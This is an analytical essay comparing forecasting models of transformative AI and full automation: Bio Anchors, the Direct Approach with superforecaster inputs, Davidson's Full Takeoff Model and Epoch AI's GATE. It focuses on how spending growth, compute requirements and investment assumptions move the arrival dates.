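Spending growth has the largest effect in both columns, followed closely by hardware. The delays in the middle column add up to 19 years, but changing all the inputs together causes a delay of 34 years, because a slowdown in one source of growth causes a longer delay when the others are slow too.

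The limit on algorithmic progress accounts for most of the delay. At the forecasters' rate, algorithms use up their 3 OOM by 2041. For the next 40 years, spending and hardware alone have to close the rest of the gap, at a combined 0.11 OOM a year. Without the limit, the forecasters' inputs would give 2056, nine years later than Cotra's date. The limit also looks too low, because developers would reach it in about six years at the 200% a year that Epoch AI's figures implied for recent algorithmic progress. Readers who reject the limit therefore have little reason to rely on the 2090 date.

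Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve more slowly for transformative AI than for narrow tasks, so Hadshar lengthened the forecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years as a robustness check. The results barely changed because, in the simplified version, algorithms reach their limit long before 2081 at either speed.

### The Direct Approach reverses one input

The second comparison, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, found that the superforecasters' inputs delayed transformative AI by 29 years and the experts' by 16, to a median of 2052. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 70% to 38% with the superforecasters' inputs and to 49% with the experts'. The experts' inputs were only slightly more optimistic, with spending growing 5.7% to 19.5% a year, compared with 6.4% to 11% for the superforecasters. When total growth is this slow, small differences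 can move the date by many years.

The tournament's forecast of algorithmic progress brought the date forward a little in Bio Anchors but delayed it a lot in Epoch AI's model. Cotra had expected slower progress than the forecasters did, while Epoch AI had extrapolated a much faster historical trend.

According to the comparison, spending growth had the largest effect, algorithmic progress had nearly as much, and the starting cost hardly mattered. The simple calculation in the next table doesn't quite reproduce that order. It uses the middle of each range, assumes that price-performance improves by 0.15 OOM a year, and sets the gap so that Epoch AI's inputs give 2036. It also assumes that once spending reaches Epoch AI's median limit, it grows no faster than the world economy.

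| Change to the superforecasters' value | Delay with no limit on algorithmic gains (years) | Delay with a limit of 6 OOM (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending growth, from 63% to 8.7% a year | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| Algorithmic progress, from 0.43 to 0.145 OOM a year | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Starting cost, from $60 million to $35 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All three | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Without a limit on algorithmic gains, slower algorithmic progress causes more than twice as much delay as slower spending growth. With a limit of 6 OOM, slower spending growth causes slightly more delay, as in the published comparison. This limit is only illustrative, and the combined delay is ten years shorter than the published one, so the table isn't enough to establish why the full model ranked the inputs as it did. But it does show that the ranking can change with an assumption unrelated to spending.

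### What the ranking measures

The formula for the arrival date from the start, $T = G/g$, makes this easier to see. If $g_i$ is the growth rate of spending, of price-performance or of algorithmic efficiency, then

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial g_i} = -\frac{G}{g^2}$$

Adding 0.1 OOM a year to growth in spending, price-performance or algorithmic progress brings the milestone forward by the same amount, at least until one of them reaches a ceiling or limit. An input can therefore rank first simply because two groups of forecasters disagree about it most. In Bio Anchors, Cotra and the superforecasters differ by 0.085 OOM a year on spending and 0.047 on price-performance, and the difference on spending also has the larger effect.

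The ranking leaves out the compute requirement. The tournament had no question about it, so the Institute kept each model's own estimate. Hadshar warns that Bio Anchors is very sensitive to this input and that, with a low requirement, the forecasters' numbers are still consistent with very short timelines. In the simplified version, their inputs delay the lifetime anchor only from 2029 to 2034. Spending growth was the largest driver among the inputs the tournament covered, but it may not be the most important input overall.

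### Mismatched questions

None of the tournament's questions matched a model input exactly. The hardware question was about the retail price of a chip, although Cotra had allowed for large companies paying a third to a half of that. The forecasts of spending and prices ran to 2050, but Bio Anchors extends them to 2100.

The measure of algorithmic progress was even narrower. It came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The forecasters estimated how much less compute a new program would need in 2024 and 2030 to match AlexNet, a program from 2012. Researchers had already cut the compute by a factor of 44 by 2019, and some forecasters doubted that anyone would bother to cut it much further. Their doubt was reasonable for an ageing test, but it has little bearing on language models.

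A subtler problem is that the superforecasters answered a different question from Cotra's. She asked what a company would pay for a training run if it had already spent $1 billion on one and saw a prospect of building transformative AI. The forecasters predicted spending without those conditions, and most of them thought transformative AI unlikely for decades. Using their answers in a model of when transformative AI becomes affordable builds some of that scepticism into the result.

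Some superforecasters also expected spending to level off because cheaper chips and better algorithms would make large budgets unnecessary. Both models treat the inputs as independent, so Bio Anchors combined this low spending with slower improvement in chip prices. Forecasters who expected low budgets because computing would be cheap would be unlikely to accept that combination, which probably makes the delay too long.

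The superforecasters' own estimates were much lower than the results the models produced from their inputs. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, which the question defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year. Their inputs produced about 35% in Bio Anchors and 53% in the Direct Approach. The experts gave 16% in the survey, and their inputs produced 65% in the Direct Approach.

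The disagreement almost disappears on the question of when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100, close to the 20% and 61% that Bio Anchors produced from their inputs. Yet in the later survey they gave only a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, under another definition. Their views on timelines were too unsettled to confirm or refute either model.

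### The forecasts against the record

The forecast of $35 million for the largest run by the end of 2024 was probably already too low when it was made. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* cites an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. OpenAI had not yet released the model, so the forecasters could not have known this. But Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so they should have found a run of that size easy to imagine.

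Later figures are further from the superforecasters' forecasts. In June 2023, the forecasting website Metaculus opened a question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, with a separate answer for each of several years. By October 2024, Metaculus had settled one of those answers at $178 million, five times the superforecasters' median and well above the $70 million at the top of their 90% range. Such estimates vary widely with the accounting method, but even Epoch AI's much lower figure of $61 million for 2023 exceeds what the superforecasters expected for 2024.

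The superforecasters have been less accurate about the growth rate of spending. On the cost trends in the previous section, the largest training run passed $300 million by 2025, a level their median forecast implied for 2050. The top of their range reached $1 billion only in 2050, but the trends reach it around 2026. Two months after the Direct Approach comparison, Epoch AI revised spending growth upward, which made the gap between the two sets of inputs far wider than the one Hadshar had tested.

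The forecasters were also too cautious about the other inputs. On one team, five of the eight people forecasting chip prices had used faulty data. Many participants relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted prices worse than those already available. The forecasters' error so far is about 0.1 OOM a year for price-performance and 0.34 to 0.50 for spending. For algorithms, it is about 0.26 if the compute requirement halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, but 0.8 if Ho's more recent best guess is right. Whether spending was their largest error therefore depends on how fast algorithms have improved.

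The same caution appears in the tournament's questions about AI ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 resolved questions. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for AI experts. But the superforecasters overestimated progress on clean hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about all technology. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. Predicting little change works for quantities that change slowly, as training costs had seemed to for a few years before 2022.

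One team justified its low spending forecast by writing that the days of "easy money" might be over, and pointed to belt-tightening at Meta and Google. Technology shares had fallen sharply that year. Hadshar notes that the same downturn made Cotra slightly less confident of a billion-dollar training run by 2025, though Cotra still expected spending to grow quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament closed, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023. Cost-cutting at the richest companies turned out to be a poor guide to their AI budgets even one year ahead. The forecasters had also let the downturn lower a growth rate that the models then applied for decades.

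## The Full Takeoff Model: an investment surge triggered by AI progress

In Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach, the forecaster chooses a spending path in advance, and it stays the same however useful AI turns out to be. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) links spending to AI's usefulness. In its Full Takeoff Model, investment surges once AI can do enough valuable work, and that investment produces better AI.

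The model forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could readily do practically all cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that using AI for a task would be profitable and organisations could adapt within a year. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. He reports both the date of full automation and the length of takeoff, the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The two results need separate treatment because the same change can bring the date forward and make takeoff longer.

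### The wake-up threshold

Investment grows at one set of rates until AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, and faster after that. Davidson calls this point "wake-up". He reasons that AI systems well short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, while investment in AI was only tens of billions when he wrote. He expects governments, armed forces and technology companies to invest as fast as they can once they grasp this.

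From that point, supply limits how fast investment can grow. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* points out that a buyer could not have spent $100 billion on AI chips in 2022, since Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $10 billion. His growth rates after wake-up are therefore guesses at how fast industries can expand, and they exclude price rises. He calls them "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

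Before wake-up, the cost of the largest training run rises from about $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030. After 2030 it grows only as fast as the world's supply of compute. Research spending grows about 4% a year for hardware and 20% for software. The table gives the growth rates after wake-up. These are continuously compounded, so 40% means multiplying by 1.49 each year.

| Quantity | Growth after wake-up | Range Davidson considers plausible | Ceiling |
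|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on compute | 22% | 10–40% | 10% of world output |
| Share of world compute used in the largest run | 72% | 55–450% | 10% of world compute |
| Hardware research spending | 17% | 8–35% | 3% of world output |
| Software research spending | 25% | 15–40% | 20% of world compute, for AIs doing the research |

The 22% comes from three comparisons. The revenue of TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, grew 14% a year over a decade and 29% in its fastest recent years. Munitions production in the Second World War mostly grew 20–45% a year. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, which suggests growth of 14–35% a year if the number of factories doubles in that time. The ceiling of 10% of world output is based on wages, which make up about 60% of GDP. If AI did the work those wages pay for, firms might spend a similar share of GDP on renting chips. Davidson reduced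 that share to allow for other costs.

The largest training run's share of world compute grew about 150% a year between 2012 and 2018, but Davidson expected engineering problems to slow that growth. His text is inconsistent about the new rate. He argues for a tenfold rise every two years, but his totals use 72% a year, at which a tenfold rise takes more than three years. The share has a ceiling of 10%, which could mean using 30% of the world's chips for four months. Combined with the ceiling on world compute spending, this limits one training run to about 1% of world output, four times what Cotra allowed. In most simulations, AGI arrives before spending gets that high.

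For hardware research, Davidson looked at American defence research, which grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and Nvidia's research budget, which grew 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. At 17% annual growth, spending would take about 20 years to reach the ceiling of about $2.5 trillion a year. His summary puts the ceiling at 1% of world output instead of 3%. Davidson uses a higher growth rate for software research because spending on it starts from a smaller base and was already growing by at least 20% a year.

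### Larger runs, cheaper chips and better algorithms

More money increases effective compute directly by paying for larger training runs, and indirectly by paying for research that makes chips cheaper and algorithms more efficient. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out separate production functions for hardware research, software research and the rest of the economy. Each combines capital, human labour and the work of AI systems.

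Both kinds of research have diminishing returns. If *A* is the efficiency of chips or algorithms and *Q* is all the research effort so far,

$$A \propto Q^{\,r}, \qquad Q(t) = \int_{-\infty}^{t} R(s)^{\lambda}\,ds$$

where *R* is research input in a given year. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their progress, because they duplicate work or get in each other's way. Each doubling of *Q* produces *r* doublings of *A*, and each doubling of *A* takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before.

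Davidson estimates *r* at 5.2 for hardware, from the price-performance of graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. The model lowers this value as chips approach physical limits. For software, he starts from image recognition, where efficiency grew 52% a year while research input grew about 20%, which gives roughly 2.5. He then halves this to 1.25, following Cotra's more cautious assumption for transformative AI.

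Because *Q* is cumulative, extra spending takes years to have much effect. Suppose annual spending on hardware research has long grown at 5% and jumps to 17% growth. The growth rate of *Q* passes 10% only after about eight years. With *λ* set to 1, the faster growth adds 0.19 OOM to price-performance in the first five years. Raising the growth rate of software research from 20% to 25% adds only 0.05 OOM over the same period.

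The surge enlarges training runs much sooner. If the largest run's share of world compute has room to grow by 1 OOM, it does so in a little over three years. Faster growth in chip production adds about another 0.35 OOM in five years, assuming that world spending on compute would otherwise have grown 6% a year, as semiconductor revenue did from 2012 to 2020. Larger runs therefore account for about 85% of the surge's effect in its first five years.

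The model does not include a one-time jump in research spending at wake-up, and Davidson worries that this makes it too conservative. On the same assumptions, doubling the hardware research budget overnight would add a further 0.56 OOM in five years, three times as much as the faster growth adds.

AI systems also contribute to research, and their contribution multiplies that of human investment, so if each alone would double research input, together they quadruple it. Davidson estimates that AI's contribution overtakes that of rising human investment when AI can do about 25% of research tasks, or somewhat more once bottlenecks are included, such as the compute needed for experiments in software research. AI also speeds up economic growth, which raises spending on training because the model sets that spending as a share of output.

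### What moves the arrival date

Davidson's best-guess compute requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which gives full automation in 2044. Across 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, the median date is 2043. The table below ranks the changes whose effect on the date he reports.

| Change | Full automation arrives earlier by |
|---|---|
| Median compute requirement of 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶ | 9.6 years |
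| AI speeds up research and economic growth before AGI | About 6 years |
| Longer thinking time can replace some training compute | About 5 years |
| Returns to software research are 2.5 instead of 1.25 | About 3 years |
| Spending on the largest run grows faster than in Bio Anchors | About 2 years |

Spending ranks last, though the ranking is rough because the changes differ in size. A change of 5 OOM in the compute requirement is very large, but well within the uncertainty about that requirement. The spending figure is based on the difference between two forecasters' assumptions and does not show the effect of an extreme boom.

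Timing partly explains this. In the Monte Carlo analysis published with the model, the median year for wake-up is 2036, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2083. In the median case, full automation arrives about seven years after wake-up, so the surge has about seven years to affect that date. Growth before wake-up matters more because it also determines when the surge begins.

Davidson's best guess is that 100% automation requires 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute than 20% automation, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap means that AI becomes useful earlier, attracts investment earlier and has longer to speed up research. AGI therefore arrives sooner, even though takeoff takes longer.

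### What moves the length of takeoff

The compute requirement also ranks first for the length of takeoff, followed by the gap, the penalty for adding researchers in parallel, and the returns to software research. The other three inputs in Davidson's top seven, which does not include investment growth, are how easily AI can automate research, how much the remaining human tasks hold it back, and how far thinking time can replace training.

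Lowering the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. A low requirement rules out a very wide gap. It also means AI becomes useful while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can scale up quickly by taking a larger share.

A simplified version of the model shows how the investment rates compare with the other inputs. It uses the growth rates and research equation above, assumes wake-up has happened by the start of a 4 OOM gap, and leaves out AI's own contribution. Crossing the gap takes 7.7 years, close to the 8 that Davidson gets from a similar calculation. The values in the table come from his ranges, except those for the room below the ceiling, where zero means a ceiling ten times lower.

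| Input | Slower and faster values | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | 8 and 1 OOM | 15.5 and 1.6 |
| Returns to software research | 0.8 and 5 | 8.5 and 4.2 |
| Room to increase the largest run's share of compute | 0 and 2 OOM | 9.8 and 5.8 |
| Growth of hardware research spending | 8% and 35% | 8.7 and 6.2 |
| Growth of world spending on compute | 10% and 40% | 8.7 and 6.6 |
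| Growth of software research spending | 15% and 40% | 8.2 and 7.0 |
| All three spending growth rates together | Slower and faster values above | 11.3 and 5.2 |

Changing any single growth rate doesn't shift the result by much more than a year and a half, but the rates are unlikely to change separately. Davidson's simulations assume they are strongly correlated, since whatever leads investors to spend more on chips will probably lead them to spend more on research too. Changing all three rates together affects the result more than changing the returns to software research, but less than changing the gap.

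AI's own contribution would shrink all these differences. Davidson found that it shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, so a one-year delay in the table might be five months in the full model. A run of the full model with inputs updated to 2024 supports this. Raising the growth rate of semiconductor spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% shortens takeoff by about four months.

### Entering a bust or a boom

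Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where anyone can run the model with their own inputs. To simulate a bust, a user can remove the effect of wake-up by keeping investment's growth rates the same after it as before. In the simplified version, crossing the 4 OOM gap then takes 16 years instead of 7.7. In a milder bust, with all three growth rates after wake-up at the bottom of Davidson's ranges, crossing it takes 11.3 years. A user can also lower the ceilings. Cutting the ceiling on the largest run's share of compute to a tenth adds 2.1 years if the run was already using that tenth.

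If the investment surge starts later, full automation is delayed by less time than the surge is, because chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime. In the simplified version of the model, starting the surge two years later delays full automation by about 11 months.

A level shock has different effects before and after wake-up. If a crisis cuts spending on the largest run to a tenth of its level some years before wake-up, and the old growth rate then resumes, wake-up comes four years late at the slow growth rates Davidson assumes for the 2030s. Full automation is only 2.2 years late, because the largest run then has a smaller share of the world's chips and more room to grow. The same cut just after wake-up causes no delay, because the run still reaches its ceiling before the gap closes. This holds only if investors resume the surge straight after the crash.

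To model a boom, the user raises the growth rates. With all three at the top of their ranges, the gap takes 5.2 years to cross. Davidson also describes a more abrupt case, in which one large buyer contracts for most of a year's output from Nvidia or TSMC and trains a model with 100 times the compute of any before it. That could cross a gap of 2 OOM almost at once. With a gap of 4 OOM and the same room to expand, the deal would save only about five months over the ordinary surge, which would use most of that room anyway.

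The model is poorly suited to representing a bust after the investment surge, because wake-up happens once and investors never lose interest again. If AI automated the easy tasks, attracted heavy investment and then stalled for lack of good training data, investors might well retreat, and takeoff could be long even with a modest compute requirement. To represent this, a user would have to lower the growth rates from the beginning of the surge, which would put the slump in the wrong years.

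### Investment without profit

The model leaves out investors' expected returns. Davidson acknowledges that he doesn't model the incentives to invest in training runs or research, and calls his assumptions about investment before and after wake-up "hacky". If firms found that a $5 billion training run earned back its cost but a $20 billion run would not, they would stop at $5 billion. In the model, spending would keep rising once AI passed the 6% threshold. *GATE* (2025), by contrast, derives investment from expected returns.

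Another problem is that a user can change the date of the surge by accident. The model calculates the compute needed for each level of automation from only two inputs, the requirement for full automation and the gap. If *C₅* and *C₂₀* are the requirements for automating 5% and 20% of tasks, and *W* is the gap in OOM, the code sets

$$\log_{10} C_{5} = \log_{10} C_{20} - \frac{2.5}{7}\,W$$

Each extra OOM between the compute requirements for 20% and 100% automation therefore lowers the requirement for the first 5% by 0.36 OOM. If a user raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP but leaves the requirement for 20% at 10³², wake-up comes 2.4 years earlier and investment surges sooner, even though the user's view of the easy tasks hasn't changed. If the thresholds below 20% depend only on the 20% requirement, wake-up does not move and takeoff takes 11 years instead of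 8.6.

The model gives an equally odd result in the reverse case, where 20% automation still needs 10³² FLOP but a new technique then makes full automation possible with hardly any more. The requirement for full automation has fallen ten-thousandfold, but AGI arrives only a little over a year sooner, because the model also moves wake-up three years later. With the alternative thresholds, AGI arrives 3.4 years sooner. Anyone using the model to compare the effects of spending and the compute requirement should correct for this, because part of the requirement's apparent effect comes from a change in the timing of investment.

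In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer raises a broader doubt about the report's sensitivity analysis. The reviewer argues that changing one input while leaving the rest at their defaults can mislead, because each input's effect depends on the others. The reviewer asks for each input's average effect across many settings of the others, and also suggests testing the model by starting it in 2012 and comparing its forecasts with what happened over the following decade.

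The reviewer also objected to simply multiplying hardware by software. The reviewer cites a comparison in which the advantage of transformers grows by about 0.18 OOM for every OOM of compute. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also show this advantage growing with compute. The model leaves out such gains from larger training runs, so it may understate the effect of spending.

### The 2040 forecast with faster growth

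The website's default settings, which allow longer thinking time to replace some training, gave full automation in about 2040. Under these settings, effective compute grew about 2.5× a year before wake-up. Epoch AI's figures for the early 2020s imply about 12× a year, with physical compute growing 4–5× and algorithms improving 3×. With this faster growth, the model gives full automation in late 2034.

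| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original defaults | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement rests on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. With Davidson's assumptions about the gap, that guess gives a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. Estimates of 1% to 10% seem equally defensible, so the 2028 date is much less certain than the 2034 one. A pessimistic version that assumes 1%, a wider gap and a serious slowdown in compute gives a date of about 2035.

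The shift of five or six years is large, but not all of it comes from spending, because the new inputs also speed up chip and algorithm research. The lower requirement alone moves the date by eight years.

Spending has also grown faster than the model's wake-up mechanism would predict. The cost of the largest run has been growing 2.4× to 3.5× a year, while Davidson's rates imply about 2.6× even after wake-up. Capital spending by the giant cloud companies is growing about 70% a year. Davidson expected world spending on compute to grow 25% a year once everyone was trying as hard as possible, and would have been surprised by more than 49%. This comparison is imperfect because his figure covers chip production, adjusted for inflation, whereas cloud companies also pay for buildings and can divert chips from other uses.

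Either AI has already passed the 6% threshold, or investors acted on what they expected AI to do later. Nobody measures accurately enough what share of tasks AI could readily automate to tell which is true. If investors moved early, the surge should make AGI arrive sooner but slow takeoff, because developers will have used up some of the room for larger training runs before AI becomes very capable.

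## GATE: investment that the model works out for itself

Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. In the model, a single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, divides the world's output each year among consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. The planner chooses the division that gives a representative household the most welfare over the long run. GATE has no trigger like the one in the Full Takeoff Model, where investment surges once AI passes a threshold, whether or not the money earns a return.

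GATE therefore calculates spending on AI rather than taking it as an input. To study a boom or a bust, a user has to change something that makes investment in AI more or less worthwhile.

### The planner's problem

As Epoch AI explains in the model's documentation, the planner maximises

$$W=\int_0^\infty U(c_t)\,e^{-(\beta-n)t}\,dt,\qquad U(c)=\frac{c^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}$$

Here *c* is consumption per person, *U* is the welfare it brings, *β* is the rate at which the household discounts the future (5% a year by default), and *n* is population growth. The parameter *η* measures how strongly the household prefers steady consumption (1.45 by default). A household that expects automation to make it far richer has less reason to save now, and a higher *η* strengthens that effect.

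The planner cannot use more than the world produces in a year:

$$\text{consumption} + I_K + I_Q + I_H + I_S \le Y$$

The planner invests in ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. Chips and research add to effective compute. The planner uses part of this compute to train AI, which increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and the rest to run AI workers on those tasks. The extra output pays for more investment. Full automation, which includes physical work, needs 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP with 2025 algorithms, a figure that Epoch AI took from Bio Anchors.

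Extra money has only a weak effect on research. For software efficiency *S*,

$$\text{growth rate of } S = \theta\,S^{-\phi}\,I_S^{\,\lambda}$$

where *φ* makes further improvements harder to find and *θ* fits the equation to a starting growth rate of 70% a year. A second factor slows growth to zero as software approaches a limit of 10,000 times today's efficiency. Since *λ* is only 0.14, a tenfold larger research budget multiplies the growth rate by 10⁰·¹⁴, or 1.38. Software would then improve by 97% a year, and after a tenfold cut by 51%. Hardware research has the same exponent, so in the short run a funding shock acts mainly through the number of chips.

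### The cost of building quickly

Chip factories and their suppliers take time to expand, so GATE charges the planner more per chip when the stock grows quickly. If *u* is the computing power added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the cost relative to the ordinary price is

$$\frac{(1+a\,u)^{\chi}-1}{\chi\,a\,u}$$

By default, the timescale *a* is two years and the exponent *χ* is 4. Chips fail at a rate of 30% a year. Replacing only the failed chips costs 2.3 times the ordinary price, while adding as much computing power as already exists costs 10 times the ordinary price. Epoch AI considers exponents from 3 to 5 plausible, which would put the second multiple between 4.3 and 24.

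The default adjustment costs look too steep. If the stock of compute grew 2.5× a year, as chip sales have, buyers would pay more than ten times the ordinary price under the formula, which is far more than they actually pay. Epoch AI's explanation of the setting is also unreliable. In its example, with quadratic costs and a one-year timescale, adjustment costs consume about 70% of the investment, but the printed equation gives 27%.

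The formula still shows how adjustment costs would spread out a shock if someone imposed one. Suppose the stock of compute is growing 70% a year when spending on chips suddenly changes by a factor of ten, then resumes growing at its old rate. The table shows how far the stock moves from the path it would have followed without the shock, in orders of magnitude (OOM).

| Years after the change | Tenfold cut, default costs | Tenfold cut, no adjustment costs | Tenfold jump, default costs | Tenfold jump, no adjustment costs |
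|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.33 | +0.23 | +0.80 |
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.79 | +0.53 | +0.97 |
| 5 | −0.69 | −0.96 | +0.72 | +1.00 |

In the formula for a level shock at the start, a tenfold change in spending has its full effect of one OOM immediately. Here the effect takes more than five years to get close to one OOM, so a crash shortly before the milestone would barely delay it, and a late boom would barely bring it forward. Adjustment costs matter most for a boom, because existing chips soften the effect of a cut.

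These costs limit how fast chips accumulate, but in the default run the planner's spending still jumps to about a quarter of world output in the first year.

### Three optional settings

GATE's default planner collects all the benefits of research, can move workers freely between tasks, and knows from the start that AI will eventually automate every task. Three optional settings relax these assumptions.

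With investor uncertainty switched on, the planner assigns probabilities to different limits on automation and therefore invests less at first. In Epoch AI's example, investors give a 50% chance that AI can automate at most half of all tasks, 30% that it can automate at most 80%, and 20% that it can automate everything. Once automation passes 50%, they discard the first possibility and divide its probability equally between the other two, which leaves 55% and 45%. Bayes' rule would give 60% and 40%.

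The second setting, the research wedge, represents companies that capture only part of the value of their discoveries because competitors copy them. When the planner estimates what research will achieve, the model divides research spending by the wedge, a chosen number. Even a wedge of 10 makes the planner expect only 28% less improvement from a given budget, again because *λ* is so small.

In the third setting, workers can't change tasks at all. People whose work AI takes over can't help with the tasks that still need humans, so those tasks limit output more, and less is left to invest.

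### Default and modified runs

Potlogea and Ho (2025) switch these settings on in *AI and explosive growth redux*, using a wedge of 10 and investors who face a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks.

| Result | Default | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2025, as a share of world output | 24% | About 15%, with uncertainty and the research wedge |
| Growth of world output during automation | Can exceed 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated | 12% a year with 40% automated, with all three settings |
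| When growth passes 30% a year | With 50–70% of tasks automated | Around full automation, with all three settings |

The research wedge alone barely changes investment in 2025, and uncertainty accounts for most of the fall. The fall has little immediate effect on compute. If all the money went on chips, cutting investment from 24% to 15% of output would reduce first-year purchases by 12–14%, because the last trillions mostly cover the extra cost of buying quickly.

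Potlogea and Ho compare the two runs at given levels of automation and don't say how many years the settings add. The launch essay for *GATE* gives only a rough timeframe, reporting that the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research.

The default run predicts 23% growth in world output in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Much of this early surge probably does not depend on an investment boom. GATE starts with a largest training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but with enough chips to perform 10²⁸ FLOP a year. By default, AI begins to take over new tasks at about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP, and longer thinking time can replace 2.5 orders of magnitude of that. A training run of roughly 10²⁸ FLOP is therefore enough, and the planner can reach it in about a year by redirecting existing chips, although rival companies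 cannot pool the world's chips like this.

### Optimal and actual spending

The default planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners have committed to Stargate, their data-centre project, but that commitment is not a single year's spending.

GATE's figure for annual investment in compute is $200 billion, based on what the major AI companies spent in 2024. If that grew by 70% a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the hyperscalers' capital spending, it came to roughly $340 billion in 2025 and $580 billion in 2026. The planner's $25 trillion is about 74 times the 2025 figure and 43 times the 2026 figure. At the same growth rate, actual spending would reach $25 trillion in about 2033.

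With the default adjustment costs, a planner that spent the whole $25 trillion on chips would get only about four to five times as much new computing power in the first year as $340 billion would buy. At least 97% of the $25 trillion would go to the extra cost of expanding quickly.

Potlogea and Ho justify the huge sum by the potential returns. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of that under full automation, so it could be worth paying trillions to reach full automation sooner. They suggest several reasons why real investors spend so much less. Companies may expect regulation or heavy taxes on their profits, investors may doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply, and people may assume that the future will resemble the past. Potlogea and Ho say they cannot identify the main cause, but they treat the result as some evidence that the world invests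 too little in AI.

That evidence is weak. Even with uncertainty and the research wedge added, the model's investment remains far above actual levels, so either other obstacles matter more or the model is badly wrong about the returns. It is also unclear who would supply the money. Epoch AI puts gross saving at about 27% of world output, and the planner's default AI budget would absorb nearly all of it. Ordinary capital would need a similar amount just to replace what wears out. The planner can make the world consume less to fund both, but companies have to persuade lenders and shareholders.

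The gap suggests that actual spending is not close to any limit set by the potential value of automation. If investors became convinced that full automation was coming, spending could rise a great deal. GATE is of little use for estimating how likely they are to become convinced, or when.

### Which settings move the date

Epoch AI has not published an analysis comparing how much GATE's investment settings and its other inputs affect automation dates. A sensitivity analysis is still only planned, according to GATE's documentation. Epoch AI did publish a basic ranking of parameters for the Full Takeoff Model, which it mentions in its introduction to that model's website.

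In Epoch AI's experience, the parameters that matter most are the compute requirement, the range of compute over which automation happens, and the returns to hardware and software research. Epoch AI does not list adjustment costs or investors' beliefs among them.

The size of the ranges supports this. Epoch AI considers compute requirements from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range of 8 OOM. The 74-fold gap between optimal and estimated spending in 2025 corresponds to 0.6 to 0.7 OOM of new chips in the first year, and would approach 1.9 OOM if it lasted for many years. The chip estimates leave out the effect of spending on research and economic growth, so they are only a rough guide to the full model.

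The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried a few different settings on GATE's website for their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Fradkin narrowed the range over which automation happens, from 55% to 40% of the distance between today's largest run and the full requirement. This delayed the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028 and full automation by a bit. Benzell chose the most pessimistic values the site allowed and still got 10% growth in 2030. These trials were informal, and neither economist changed the investment settings separately.

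Such trials also need repeating, because the solver can settle on a poor answer. It starts from a guess and keeps adjusting the planner's choices to increase welfare. Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to alter the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot. A small difference in dates between two runs may be a solver error.

### Objections from both directions

Epoch AI published two outside reviews of the paper. One, by the economist Ben Golub, is largely favourable and recommends the paper for an economics journal. Golub considers the planner a reasonable place to start because, research spillovers aside, private investors would make the same choices if markets were sufficiently complete. He also thinks it very important to add taxes and subsidies on investment to the model, which would be easy to do and could have large effects on timelines.

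Golub also points out that companies may invest too much. In a winner-take-all market, each may overspend in the hope of a monopoly, and none of them bears the risks that AI creates for everyone else. GATE's research wedge can only reduce investment, so it cannot represent this overinvestment. Fradkin guesses that underinvestment is the larger effect. Benzell worries more about waste, since five leading laboratories may duplicate one another's training runs. Dividing training compute by five would reduce it by 0.7 orders of magnitude, which Benzell thinks might slow progress by only a year.

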